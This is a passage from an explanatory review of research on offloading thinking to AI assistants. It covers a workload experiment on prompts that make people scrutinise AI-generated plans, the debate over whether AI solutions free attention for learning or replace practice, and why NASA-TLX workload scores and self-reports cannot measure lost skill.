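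Average workload, based on five of the NASA-TLX ratings, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .39), so people could do some extra checking without finding the whole job noticeably heavier. But when asked specifically about the prompts, people found the question about assumptions less mentally demanding than the two questions together (p = .01).

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than those who imagined a step failing (p = .008). Neither group differed significantly from people who got no extra question, so there is little evidence that either exercise worked better than an ordinary review.

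A second analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. People who looked for assumptions had the highest unadjusted accuracy of any group, but in the adjusted analysis they had lower odds of judging the work accurately than people with no extra question (odds ratio 0.45). The ranking of the tasks also reversed, and the faulty plans became easier to judge than the sound ones. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in that analysis, which could explain both differences.

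Everyone in the experiment had AI for every task. The experiment shows that designers can add some scrutiny with little increase in reported workload, but it does not show whether people would be more careful once the questions stopped appearing.

### Freed capacity or lost practice

The argument for offloading is that it frees limited attention for learning. A novice facing unfamiliar algebra may use all their attention looking for a way to begin and have none left for understanding why the method works. Bounajim describes a well-established finding that novices learn more by studying a problem with its solution than by trying to solve it without guidance. An assistant can supply as many of these worked examples as a learner wants.

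Some experiments with AI support this argument. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites one in which students learned more from an AI tutor designed around good teaching practice than from active learning in class, and another in which AI-written mathematics hints worked about as well as hints written by human tutors. Su and colleagues cite research by Lira and others in which practising writing with AI improved people's later unaided writing, apparently because the AI gave them good examples to learn from.

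The opposing argument is that people learn to do something by doing it. A learner who reads a solution has not had to choose the first step, remember a rule or correct a mistake, as they will in an exam. Yan and colleagues add that learners can hand over the checking to AI as well. They describe an experiment in which students writing essays with AI let it compare their drafts with the marking criteria. Normally the students would have made that comparison themselves and found out what to improve.

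Reading a solution helps learners in the research on worked examples but seems to harm them in the research on assistants. What the learner does next may explain the difference. A worked example is useful if the learner studies each step and then tries a similar problem alone. If the learner copies the result and asks for the next one, the solution replaces the practice. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same AI solutions and requiring a randomly chosen half of the participants to solve a matching problem without help before moving on.

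Offloading is more likely to help when the assistant takes over work that is not the point of the exercise, or when the learner is too new to the subject to make progress alone. It also helps if people spend the time they save on the harder parts of the task. Time pressure may also matter. In a study by Zhi and others, cited by Su and colleagues, early access to an LLM improved critical thinking when people were short of time but could make it worse when they had plenty.

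Harm is more likely when the assistant does the task the person will later have to do alone, and when a full answer is the easiest thing to get. More experienced learners may also gain less from detailed explanations. Bounajim describes research in which too much guidance held these learners back because they had to reconcile it with methods they already knew.

### What a workload score leaves out

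The NASA-TLX cannot show whether the saved effort would have built a skill, even when its subscales are examined separately, because the mental demand question combines thinking, remembering, searching and deciding in one rating. Suppose one student stops searching for sources and another stops trying to remember the argument. Both students' ratings can fall by 20 points, though only the second student has given up practice that would have helped in an exam.

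Asking people whether they learned anything is not a reliable substitute for testing them. The pupils in English schools found the chatbot more helpful than the notes, although they learned more from the notes. In the experiment by Bastani and others, students who had practised with unrestricted ChatGPT did not realise that their exam performance had suffered.

A study of reduced effort needs a record of people's requests, a later test without the assistant, and a comparison group that practised without AI. A score of 62% on a fractions test is hard to interpret without the comparison group's score, such as 65%.
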